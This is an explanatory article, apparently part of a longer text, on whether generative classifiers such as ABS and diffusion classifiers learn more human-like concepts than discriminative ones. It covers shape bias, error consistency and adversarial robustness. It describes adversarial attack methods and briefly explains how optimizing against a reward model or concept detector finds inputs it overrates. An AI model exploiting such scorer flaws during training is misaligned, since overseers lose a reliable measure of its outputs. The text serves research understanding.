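# Generative and discriminative training as routes to human-like concepts

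## Two ways to train a classifier, and how likeness to humans is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. A *discriminative classifier* learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x, whereas a *generative classifier* learns p(x|y), the probability of an input given a label. In effect, a generative classifier has one model of what cats look like and another of what dogs look like, and it picks the label whose model fits the photograph best.

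Jaini, Clark and Geirhos point out in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023) that until recently only discriminative classifiers could handle difficult photographs. Those classifiers match people on many standard tests, but they tend to make different mistakes and rely on different features. Now that good image generators exist, researchers can test the effect of the training objective. A network that has learned to produce pictures of cats may have a more human-like concept of a cat than one that has only learned to tell cats from dogs. This question also matters outside vision, because developers use learned scorers and detectors to steer the training of other AI systems.

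### From p(x|y) to a decision

A generative classifier needs one extra step before it can name a class, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Here p(y) is the prior, or how common the label is overall. The denominator p(x) is the same for every label, so the classifier can ignore it and pick the y with the largest p(x|y)p(y). If all labels are equally common, the prior can be ignored too, and the classifier picks the label that makes the input most probable.

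Take a photograph of a cow on a beach, and suppose that the only classes are cow and camel, equally common. A toy model describes each photograph by two features, the animal's outline and the ground, which is either grass or sand. Among cow photographs, 95% show a cow-like outline and 5% show sand. Among camel photographs, 2% show a cow-like outline (an odd camera angle, perhaps) and 90% show sand. If outline and ground are independent within each class, then

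- p(x|cow) = 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475
- p(x|camel) = 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018

The classifier outputs "cow", which has a probability of 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.018), or about 73%. But if camels were nine times as common as cows, the products would be 0.00475 for cow and 0.0162 for camel, and this prior would change the output to "camel".

A discriminative classifier might learn only to associate sand with camels and grass with cows. It would label 92.5% of ordinary photographs correctly but mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. The ground is a *spurious feature* because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. Researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning.

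Bayes' rule is an identity, so it doesn't favour generative training. A discriminative classifier that had learned p(y|x) perfectly would also give the beach cow 73%. The case for generative training therefore has to be about imperfect networks and which features they learn first from limited data.

### The usual argument for each

The classic argument for discriminative training is that it solves only the problem at hand. Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". A classifier that only has to tell cats from dogs, for example, doesn't need to model every hair of a cat. In 2001 they compared two simple classifiers and found that the discriminative one ends with the lower error, though the generative one may reach its own final error with fewer examples. Discriminative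 models also usually give an answer faster. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024), in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, note that a discriminative model is trained directly to make the inference the user wants, whereas a generative model usually needs further computation to invert the model. In the simplest scheme, the generative model scores the image once for every candidate label.

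The weakness of the discriminative objective is that it rewards any feature that predicts the label, and once the predictions are good there is little pressure to learn anything else. An experiment in Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, shows how little a classifier needs to learn to predict many labels correctly. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a CNN (convolutional neural network) was then the standard kind of image classifier. One CNN was modified to use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are far too small to contain an object's outline. It still placed the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, a standard CNN without that restriction. On versions of the photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings,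 which destroys the original textures, the patch network reached only 10.0% even after training on such images, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) proposes that generative training should discourage a classifier from using shortcuts, such as relying only on a patch of fur, because the objective forces the model to account for the whole input, including the outline.

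The toy example shows how that argument can fail, because accounting for the whole input includes accounting for the sand. If only 1% of cow photographs showed sand instead of 5%, p(x|cow) would fall to 0.0095, below the 0.018 for camel, and the generative classifier would get the beach cow wrong too. A generative objective makes the model account for the outline, but it does not make the outline matter more than the ground. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real generative classifiers resist shortcuts.

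The terms "generative" and "discriminative" are a more reliable guide to how a model was built than to what it contains. Peters and colleagues point out that a network trained only to label images could learn part of the joint distribution of images and labels. They also note that a feedforward network, which passes the image through its layers once, can in principle perform inference on a generative model.

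The idea that seeing is generative is older than computers. The nineteenth-century German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz held that people perceive whatever objects would have to be there to produce the impression on their senses, a view that Peters and colleagues summarise as "we must imagine to infer". In machine vision, this idea developed into *analysis by synthesis*, which means recognising an input by searching for the causes or label from which a generative model would best reproduce it.

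### The model-vs-human benchmark

Researchers test whether a classifier sees as people do by having people and models label the same images. Most of this work uses one set of human data, the model-vs-human benchmark from Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Five of its 17 datasets each apply a single manipulation: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, images repainted in another style, and images whose shape and texture conflict. The other twelve distort photographs, most of them at varying strengths, with noise, blur, reduced contrast, rotation and the like. Ninety observers completed 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, an image appeared for 200 milliseconds, a noise pattern replaced it, and the observer chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog or airplane.

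The exposure was deliberately kept short to limit feedback processing in the brain, which makes the comparison with feedforward networks fairer. "Human-like" here therefore means like a person who has had a fifth of a second to look. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, put average human accuracy on the benchmark at 0.72, and people would presumably do better with more time.

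That figure is an *out-of-distribution accuracy*, meaning accuracy on kinds of input not seen in training. It is the simplest of the benchmark's measures, and it no longer distinguishes human-like models from the rest. By 2021 the best models were already more accurate than the observers on most of the 17 datasets, some of them just by training on far more images. Two other measures concern how a model gets its answers right or wrong.

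### Shape bias

The conflicting images come from the 2018 work on texture. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. *Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that name either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

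People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three CNNs in the main comparison lay between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose a model labels 1,200 conflicting images and gives 300 shape answers, 100 texture answers and 800 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 300/400, or 75%, although it recognised the shape in only a quarter of the images. A model with 900 shape answers, 300 texture answers and no others would also score 75%. A model's shape bias can therefore rise because it recognises shapes better or only because it recognises textures less well.

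Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that when ImageNet-trained CNNs may answer with any of their labels, they name the shape in only 4% of the conflicting images on average and the texture in 21%. When only a preselected set of labels counts, the averages are 20% and 30%. The shape-bias formula gives 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and images.

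Researchers also dispute whether the test measures what it is named for. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which adds evidence for the texture class. They also object that the human observers answered by clicking on icons of object silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. They instead remove one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. After smoothing that suppresses texture, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. After they cut images into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shape, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. These results suggest that the older CNNs rely more on local shape than on texture. There is still a large gap between people and these networks, but here it appears as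 the networks' greater reliance on local shape.

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that training ResNet-50 on the repainted photographs raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The objective was discriminative both times, and only the data changed. Discriminative training therefore doesn't always produce a low shape bias, and a high shape bias is weak evidence that a model was trained with a generative objective.

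### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different images. *Error consistency*, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for comparing people with networks, measures whether they get the same images right and wrong. Raw agreement will not do, because two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of images even if they never share an error. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

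$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share to expect if their errors were unrelated. Suppose that a person and a model label 100 images with these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
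| Person right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 62 + 12 = 74 images. By chance alone, they would agree on a proportion of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. So κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. According to Wolff and colleagues, two people reach only 0.43 on average on the benchmark, so 0.32 is fairly high for a model.

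Even after the correction for chance, κ still depends on accuracy. If two observers have accuracies of 80% and 70% on 100 images, they can at most both get 70 right and both get 20 wrong, which caps κ at about 0.74. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which exactly one observer is perfect and κ is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy. A model that became much more accurate than people on this benchmark would therefore have to score as less human-like on this measure.

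The measure is also noisy. In simulations with 400 trials, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval around κ spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the benchmark. They also reanalysed the benchmark's data and confirmed that people agree with one another more than models agree with people, but each model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it. Differences of a few hundredths between two models therefore deserve little weight unless someone has tested them statistically.

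Even a high κ would not show that two systems use the same method. Two sorting programs, for example, can use different algorithms and always return the same list. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat similar errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient to prove one.

Comparisons between training objectives can also be confounded by other differences between the networks. In the 2021 benchmark study, networks trained by SimCLR, a method that learns from images without labels, handled noise and low contrast unusually well. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary supervised networks did just as well when their training images had gone through the same random crops, colour distortions and blurring, which suggests that these image changes, rather than the objective, explained the result. A generative classifier may likewise differ from a discriminative one in its training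 data, its size or the resolution of its input, any of which could make it behave differently.

### Inputs that someone has searched for

None of the 17 datasets contains an *adversarial example*: an input changed slightly, by deliberate search, so that a model misclassifies it. A typical search computes how the model's error responds to each pixel, nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. To keep the result close to the original, the searcher limits the size of the change, and there are three common ways to measure it:

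- L0 counts how many values changed.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

The norm determines which of two changes to an image counts as larger. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, which is hard to see, gives an L0 of 150,528, an L2 of about 12.2 and an L-infinity of about 0.03. Turning one black pixel white gives an L0 of 3, an L2 of about 1.7 and an L-infinity of 1. A defence that holds under a limit on one norm may fail under a limit on another.

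A network's resistance to such attacks is a separate property from its likeness to humans on the benchmark. The 2021 study included five networks trained on adversarial examples, a method called *adversarial training*. Networks with stronger adversarial training had a higher shape bias and were less robust to random distortions. Rotating images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

The benchmark's images are fixed and were not chosen to target a particular model's weaknesses, and each model's score is an average over them. A *reward model*, which scores another model's outputs during that model's training, is used under different conditions, because the training pushes the other model towards whatever scores highly. The same is true of a *concept detector*, a function that detects whether a concept is present from an input or a network's internal activations, when a process searches for inputs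 that raise its output. Unlike an adversarial attack, such a search need not stay close to any real example.

Suppose a scorer is excellent except that it gives top marks to one worthless input in 100,000. The benchmark has fewer than 12,000 images, so a test of that size would most likely contain no such input, and the scorer would look flawless. A search through a million candidates would meet about ten of them and, since they score highest, would return one. *Overoptimization* means continuing to raise a learned score after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. Early in a search, higher scores may well go with better outputs, but later the search increasingly finds inputs that the scorer rates too highly. A classifier could therefore agree with people on every image in the benchmark and still be wrong about the input that a search returns.

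## Handwritten digits: analysis by synthesis and a test against human judgement

Some of the earliest evidence that a generative classifier can withstand a deliberate search for inputs that fool it comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images. Ordinary networks label about 99% of its test images correctly, and by 2018 many researchers treated it as a toy problem. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued that it was not fully solved, because no network combined that accuracy with adversarial examples that make sense to people, meaning altered images that start to look as if they could be either of two digits. Even the best defence of the time, an adversarially trained network from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, could be fooled by tiny changes that mean nothing to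 a person.

Their alternative was Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), a classifier that applies Helmholtz's idea almost literally. It tries to redraw the image as each of the ten digits and picks the digit that best accounts for the image.

### How ABS classifies a digit

ABS consists of ten *variational autoencoders*, one per digit. A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent variables, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. The latent variables of a handwritten 7 might describe its slant and stroke thickness. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises latent values far from a standard bell curve, so random values drawn from that curve should decode into plausible new images. Schott and colleagues trained each autoencoder on a single digit, so it models p(x|y) for that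 digit.

Calculating p(x|y) exactly would mean adding up the contributions of every possible setting of the latent variables, which isn't feasible. Variational autoencoders use a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

$$\log p(x|y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - D_{KL}\left[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right]$$

Here z is the latent variables, p(z) is the bell curve, and q(z|x) is the encoder's estimate of which latent values generated the image. The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the image well. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It lowers the score when the reproduction needs unusual latent values.

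Once training is over, Schott and colleagues discard the encoder. To classify an image, ABS goes through these steps for each digit:

1. It tries 8,000 random settings of the latent variables and keeps the one that scores best.
2. It improves that setting with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. It takes the resulting value of the bound as the digit's score:

$$\ell_y^*(x) = \max_z\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_y(z)-x\|^2 - D_{KL}\left[\mathcal{N}(z,\sigma_q)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\right]\right) + C$$

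G_y(z) is the drawing that the decoder for digit y makes from z, so the first term is the squared L2 distance between the drawing and the image, scaled by a constant. The last step turns the ten scores into probabilities:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y^*(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left(e^{\alpha \ell_c^*(x)} + \eta\right)}$$

The scale α sets how confident the classifier is in general, and the small constant η deals with images that resemble no digit. Suppose that for a patch of noise the exponential is 10⁻²⁰ for the digit 1 and 10⁻²⁵ for each of the others. Without η, the classifier would give 1 a probability above 99.9%, because 1 explains the image less badly than the other digits do, even though none explains it well. With η set to 10⁻⁶, every digit gets a probability of almost exactly 10%.

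Schott and colleagues also built a variant called Binary ABS, which rounds every pixel to black or white and multiplies each digit's score by a factor between 0.96 and 1.06. They learned those factors discriminatively, so this variant is not purely generative.

### Why a search replaces the encoder

The encoder can find good latent values in a single pass, but it is an ordinary neural network, and small changes to its input can make those values wrong. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, took pairs of images and searched for a small distortion of the first that would bring its latent variables close to those of the second. The decoder then produces something like the second image. On their scale, where 100 means the attack has no effect, a simple variational autoencoder for MNIST scored 27.

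If ABS relied on encoders, an attacker could alter an image of a 3 so that it still looked like a 3 but the encoder for 3 returned latent values that decode into something else. The reconstruction would be poor, the score for 3 would fall, and another digit would score highest, even though latent values that reproduce the image well still exist. ABS instead searches for those values directly.

This takes a lot of computation, because every image has to be compared with 80,000 drawings before the fine adjustment begins. The advantage is that the scores change only gradually as the image changes. Suppose the closest drawing of a 3 lies at an L2 distance of 3 from the image and the closest drawing of an 8 at a distance of 6. A change of length ε can increase the first distance and decrease the second by at most ε each. If these distances alone decided the label, no change shorter than 1.5 could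 turn the 3 into an 8, whichever pixels the attacker chose.

Schott and colleagues include the penalty on latent values in this reasoning and derive a minimum size for a successful attack on each image. The minimum averages 0.69 over the test set, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method that also guaranteed a minimum. The 0.69 figure depends on the search finding the best latent values, which they think it very nearly does.

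### Attacks under three norms

Such a guarantee usually understates a model's robustness, so Schott and colleagues also ran many attacks on each model and kept the most successful one for each image. Some attacks follow the model's gradient or an estimate of it, some reuse changes that fool a different network, and some use only the model's final answer. One attack exploits the structure of ABS by moving the image step by step towards the best drawing of a wrong digit.

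In the table, the first figure in each pair is the median size of the smallest successful change, so larger is better. The second is the accuracy that remains when the change must stay within the stated limit.

| | Ordinary CNN | CNN with rounded pixels | Madry's network | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| L0 (limit 12 pixels) | 9 / 19% | 11 / 38% | 4 / 0% | 22 / 78% | 36 / 82% |
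| L2 (limit 1.5) | 1.1 / 8% | 0.9 / 3% | 1.4 / 35% | 2.3 / 80% | 1.3 / 39% |
| L-infinity (limit 0.3) | 0.08 / 0% | 0.34 / 64% | 0.34 / 88% | 0.23 / 8% | 0.44 / 77% |

Madry's network does best within the L-infinity limit it was trained for, though Schott and colleagues point out that Binary ABS would have been well ahead at a limit of 0.35. Under L0, Madry's network is the weakest model tested. Changing four pixels is enough to make it misclassify half the images, compared with nine pixels for the undefended CNN.

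Plain ABS, by contrast, is by far the most robust model under L2 but keeps only 8% accuracy under L-infinity. This may be because its score depends on L2 distance. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.23 produces an L2 change of about 6.4, nearly three times the 2.3 that is enough when the attacker can choose the direction freely. Binary ABS does much better under L-infinity, but a good part of that improvement comes from rounding the pixels. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so rounding erases most changes smaller than 0.5, and an ordinary CNN with the same rounding already keeps 64% accuracy. Under L2, Binary ABS is about level with Madry's network. Schott and colleagues claim state-of-the-art robustness under all three norms, which is true of the two variants together but not of either one alone.

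These figures could also overstate the robustness of ABS, since an attack shows only that a change of a certain size is enough to fool a network, and a better attack might find a smaller one. Madry's network had earlier appeared to withstand L2 changes larger than 5, until an attack that needs no gradients lowered the median change needed to fool it to 1.4. Attackers can't easily compute gradients for ABS, and Schott and colleagues concede that this may have given it an unfair advantage.

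The successful attacks also look different for each model. Changes that fool the ordinary CNN are almost invisible. Those that fool Madry's network are visible but resemble stray marks, while many of the images that fool ABS look halfway between two digits. In a separate test, they started from random noise and altered it until a model gave the label 1 a probability of at least 90%. The CNN and Madry's network both reached that level on unrecognisable images, but ABS did not. Adding the constant η to a standard CNN brought no such improvement.

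### Images made to divide two models

Schott and colleagues recruited no participants and judged by eye which images make sense to people. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) tested ABS with human observers. Ordinary test images are of little use for this because good classifiers label nearly all of them correctly, and so agree with people and with one another. Golan and colleagues therefore synthesised *controversial stimuli*, images to which two models confidently give different labels.

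They let each model rate every digit separately, because a person may see two digits in an image, or none. To make an image that model A takes for a 7 and model B for a 3, they maximised this score:

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7|x),\; 1-p_A(3|x),\; p_B(3|x),\; 1-p_B(7|x)\,\}$$

If A assigns probabilities of 0.95 to 7 and 0.10 to 3, while B assigns 0.80 to 3 and 0.05 to 7, the four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, and the score is the lowest of them, 0.80. If B instead assigned 0.90 to 7, the last term and the score would drop to 0.10. The score is high only when each model assigns a high probability to its own digit and a low probability to the other's.

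The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score until it stops improving. For digits, Golan and colleagues had to estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and measuring how the score changed, because ABS itself runs a search each time it classifies. They counted an image as controversial if its score reached 0.75.

Whatever a person then answers, at least one model is wrong. Someone who sees only a 7 contradicts B, someone who sees only a 3 contradicts A, and someone who sees neither digit or both contradicts both models. Nobody needs to decide in advance what the image shows, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack relies on the assumption that the altered image still shows the original object, which may be false for large changes.

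### Scores for digits

Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST models, which form 36 pairs. They chose 20 controversial images per pair and added 100 ordinary test images, for a total of 820. Thirty people rated online how likely each image was to contain each digit, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, without feedback. A model's score is the correlation between its 8,200 ratings and a person's, averaged over the thirty people.

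| Model | All images | Controversial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Capsule network, read through its reconstructions | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Gaussian kernel density | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Small CNN, also trained on non-digits | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.921 |
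| Capsule network, ordinary output | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Small CNN | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |

ABS came first overall, and the images suggest why. When two discriminative networks disagreed, the image usually looked like meaningless texture, in which one network detected a 7 and the other a 3. When a discriminative network disagreed with ABS, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, the same one that ABS reported.

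Both capsule network rows come from the same trained network. Its usual output is discriminative, but it also has a decoder that can redraw the image as each digit. Choosing the digit with the smallest reconstruction error raised its score on controversial images from 0.439 to 0.566 without retraining. The Gaussian kernel density model has no neural network and scores each digit by how close the image is to the stored training examples. It had the highest error rate on the MNIST test set (3.21%) but came second on controversial images. Comparing the input with what each digit looks like seems to matter more here than having a sophisticated model of the digits.

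Golan and colleagues also tested other explanations for the advantage of ABS. ABS has a separate network for each digit, so they trained ten CNNs, each to detect one digit. They also tried classifiers built on features from a network trained on ImageNet, in case experience of natural images would help. Judging by the controversial images that resulted, neither change made the discriminative models as human-like as ABS. Training the small CNN on letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs as examples of non-digits raised its score from 0.516 to 0.592, but it still detected digits in images that people could not recognise.

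On ordinary digits the ranking nearly reverses. The seven other models all score between 0.88 and 0.93, while ABS scores 0.779 and the kernel density model 0.675. Because 720 of the 820 images were controversial, the overall ranking mostly reflects behaviour on those strange images, and a different mix of images could have put another model first.

No model could reach a correlation of 1, because people disagree with one another. Golan and colleagues estimated a human ceiling by predicting each person's ratings from the average of everyone else's. Every model, including ABS, fell significantly short of this ceiling, which they plot on a graph but don't give as a number.

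### CIFAR-10 and faces

Digits are an unusually easy case, so Golan and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. Seven models gave 21 pairs and 420 controversial images, and the researchers added 60 ordinary ones. They ran the experiment twice, with 30 people and a fresh set of controversial images each time.

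ABS was not included, because Schott and colleagues had reached only 54% accuracy with it on CIFAR-10. A joint energy-based model, a single network trained on both objectives at once, scored highest at 0.434. Two adversarially trained discriminative networks followed with 0.387 and 0.373, and the other discriminative networks scored between 0.268 and 0.302. The only purely generative candidate, the kernel density model, scored lowest at 0.114, and it misclassifies 61% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Every model again scored significantly below the human ceiling.

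On the controversial images alone, the joint model scored 0.351, not significantly different from the adversarially trained networks' 0.340 and 0.337. Discriminative training on adversarial examples came about as close to human judgement as the joint model did, so the CIFAR-10 result supports generative training much less than the digit result does.

The instructions may also have affected the human ratings, since people presumably find more in an image when they are told there is something to find. In pilot runs, some participants had rated every artificial image as containing nothing. Golan and colleagues then told participants that each image held hints of at least one category, asked them to give at least 25% to any category an image reminded them of, and offered a bonus for detecting difficult objects.

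*Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to faces and controlled the comparison more tightly. Its six networks shared one architecture and differed only in their training tasks and data. The 864 participants arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, and a network scored well if it ranked the pairs in a similar order. The networks' scores did not differ significantly on randomly chosen frontal faces from a computer model, but they differed clearly on controversial pairs.

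Across all conditions, three networks tied for first place, but all remained well below the human ceiling. One had learned *inverse rendering*, which means recovering the shape, texture, expression, pose and lighting that a graphics program used to produce a face. The other two were discriminative, trained on photographs to identify people or to classify everyday objects. These two beat all the others on controversial pairs of photorealistic faces. The training images mattered as well as the objective. Networks trained on photographs usually matched human judgements better than their counterparts trained on computer-generated faces, sometimes even when the test faces were computer-generated.

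Variational autoencoders did well on some of the computer-generated faces but not overall. Guo and colleagues used only the autoencoders' encoders, which ABS leaves out, so this result doesn't test ABS directly. But it counts against the idea that any generative objective will produce human-like representations. Guo and colleagues suggest that learning to reproduce pixels forces a network to encode low-level detail that matters little to how similar two faces look.

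### Why the label counts for so little

A similar problem may explain why generative classifiers failed to scale from digits to photographs. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, trace it to maximum likelihood, the standard objective of making the training data as probable as possible under the model. For an image and its label together, the quantity to minimise splits into two parts:

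$$-\log p(x,y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y|x)$$

For a model that ignores the label and treats all C classes as equally likely, the second part is log C, or about 3.3 bits with ten classes. The first part is much larger. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 colour values, and the basic model that Fetaya and colleagues trained used 3.47 bits for each, or roughly 10,700 bits per image. Predicting the colour values 0.1% more efficiently would reduce that total by about 11 bits, more than three times what the model could gain by learning to classify perfectly. A real photograph also has thousands of background features that compete with the object's outline, compared with one in the toy example of the cow on the beach.

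Their model was a normalizing flow, a network made of reversible steps that gives an exact likelihood instead of a lower bound. Trained in the basic way, it labelled 96.9% of MNIST images correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images, close to the 54% that ABS achieved. They then divided the image term of the training objective by the number of colour values and added a separate classification term, which made the objective partly discriminative. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 83.2%, while the average number of bits needed to encode each colour value rose from 3.47 to 3.54. A redesigned version reached 84.0% accuracy.

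Better accuracy did not bring the robustness seen on digits. Fetaya and colleagues gradually blended pairs of images from different classes. A good model of digits should assign a low probability to an image halfway between a 3 and a 7, and theirs did. Every blend passed as a real image in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed in all 1,179 pairs, although the threshold for passing rejected more than a fifth of real test images. On average, the model assigned the blends a slightly higher probability than real photographs. An attacker can therefore move from one class to another without passing through an image that the model rates as improbable. One attack that had to avoid detection succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image and on none of the digits, although another rarely succeeded on either.

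To test whether the problem was photographs themselves, they pasted MNIST digits onto greyscale CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The digits were as easy to tell apart as before, and the reweighted model labelled 98% of them correctly. But the model still assigned high probability to the blends, as it had with CIFAR-10. The problem therefore seems to come from variation unrelated to the label. On a plain black background, the digit itself is most of what the model has to predict.

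Fetaya and colleagues also prove that a nearly perfect model of the data can still be open to attack. Their example uses the fact that, in high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, a ball of radius 1 has less than one part in 10³² of the volume of a ball of radius 1.1. Nearly all the data of one class lies in the thin outer shell, and the model spreads that class evenly over the whole ball. This describes the data almost perfectly, but it gives the class far too little probability in the inner ball, so the model assigns points there to the other class. A small step inward from the shell causes a confident error, and nearly half of all the data can be attacked this way. The proof shows that a good fit to the data doesn't guarantee robustness, but it doesn't show that real generative classifiers must fail.

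These findings concern generative models from 2018 to 2020, and later models removed much of the practical obstacle. The text-to-image systems that Jaini, Clark and Geirhos tested in 2023 can classify full-size photographs, using a prompt for each candidate label instead of a separate autoencoder for each class. Many of them are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and are not usually trained on the exact likelihood that Fetaya and colleagues analysed. They also learn from captions, which can describe much more of an image than one of ten labels does, so ignoring the text worsens their predictions more than ignoring a digit label would. Their ability to recognise photographs does not show whether diffusion classifiers withstand attacks.

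## Text-to-image models used as classifiers

A text-to-image model learns to draw what a caption describes and never has to name the object in a photograph. Two groups nonetheless found, at about the same time, that such models can classify photographs "zero-shot", meaning without extra training for the task. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, used Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public, and Google's Imagen. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, also used Stable Diffusion.

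### Classifying by removing noise

Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. During training, the network receives an image with random noise added, together with its caption, and learns to recover the original. The noise level t runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise). A *diffusion classifier* uses this ability to choose between labels:

1. Write a prompt for each label, such as "a bad photo of a cat".
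2. Pick a random noise level and add that much noise to the photograph.
3. Denoise the result once under each prompt.
4. Measure the squared error between each denoised image and the original.
5. Repeat with new noise, take a weighted average of each prompt's errors, and choose the label with the smallest average.

In symbols, the classifier outputs

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w_t\,\|x-\tilde{x}(x_t,y,t)\|^2\right]$$

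where x_t is the noisy image, x̃ is the model's attempt to restore it under the prompt for y, and w_t is the weight given to noise level t. Imagen's errors are differences between pixels. Stable Diffusion's are differences between compressed versions of the images, which a variational autoencoder produces.

Suppose the image is a cat repainted with elephant skin, and the errors at three noise levels are these:

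| Noise level | Weight, exp(−7t) | Error with "cat" | Error with "elephant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.497 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 200 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 900 | 1,000 |

The weighted averages are about 4.2 for "cat" and 4.3 for "elephant", so the classifier outputs "cat". Using only the lowest noise level, it would have output "elephant", because that prompt helps the model slightly in restoring the skin.

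### Why the error can replace the likelihood

A generative classifier needs log p(x|y), which a diffusion model doesn't provide exactly. The model produces an image through a long chain of small denoising steps, and an exact calculation would have to add up every chain that could end in that image. ABS, the digit classifier, had the same difficulty with its latent variables, and the solution is the same kind of lower bound. The noisy versions of the image now play the part of the latent variables:

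$$\log p(x|y) \ge -\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w_t\,\|x-\tilde{x}(x_t,y,t)\|^2\right] + C$$

The squared error appears because the model predicts a bell curve centred on its best guess at each step, and the logarithm of a bell curve falls with the squared distance from its centre. C stands for two remaining terms. One doesn't involve the label, and the other, which concerns the last trace of noise, is usually small enough to ignore. So if all labels are equally common, the label with the smallest error has the highest bound.

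This is still only a bound on the likelihood. If the gap between them were wider for "cat" than for "elephant", the classifier could choose "elephant" even though the model gives the image a higher probability under "cat".

### What the weights do

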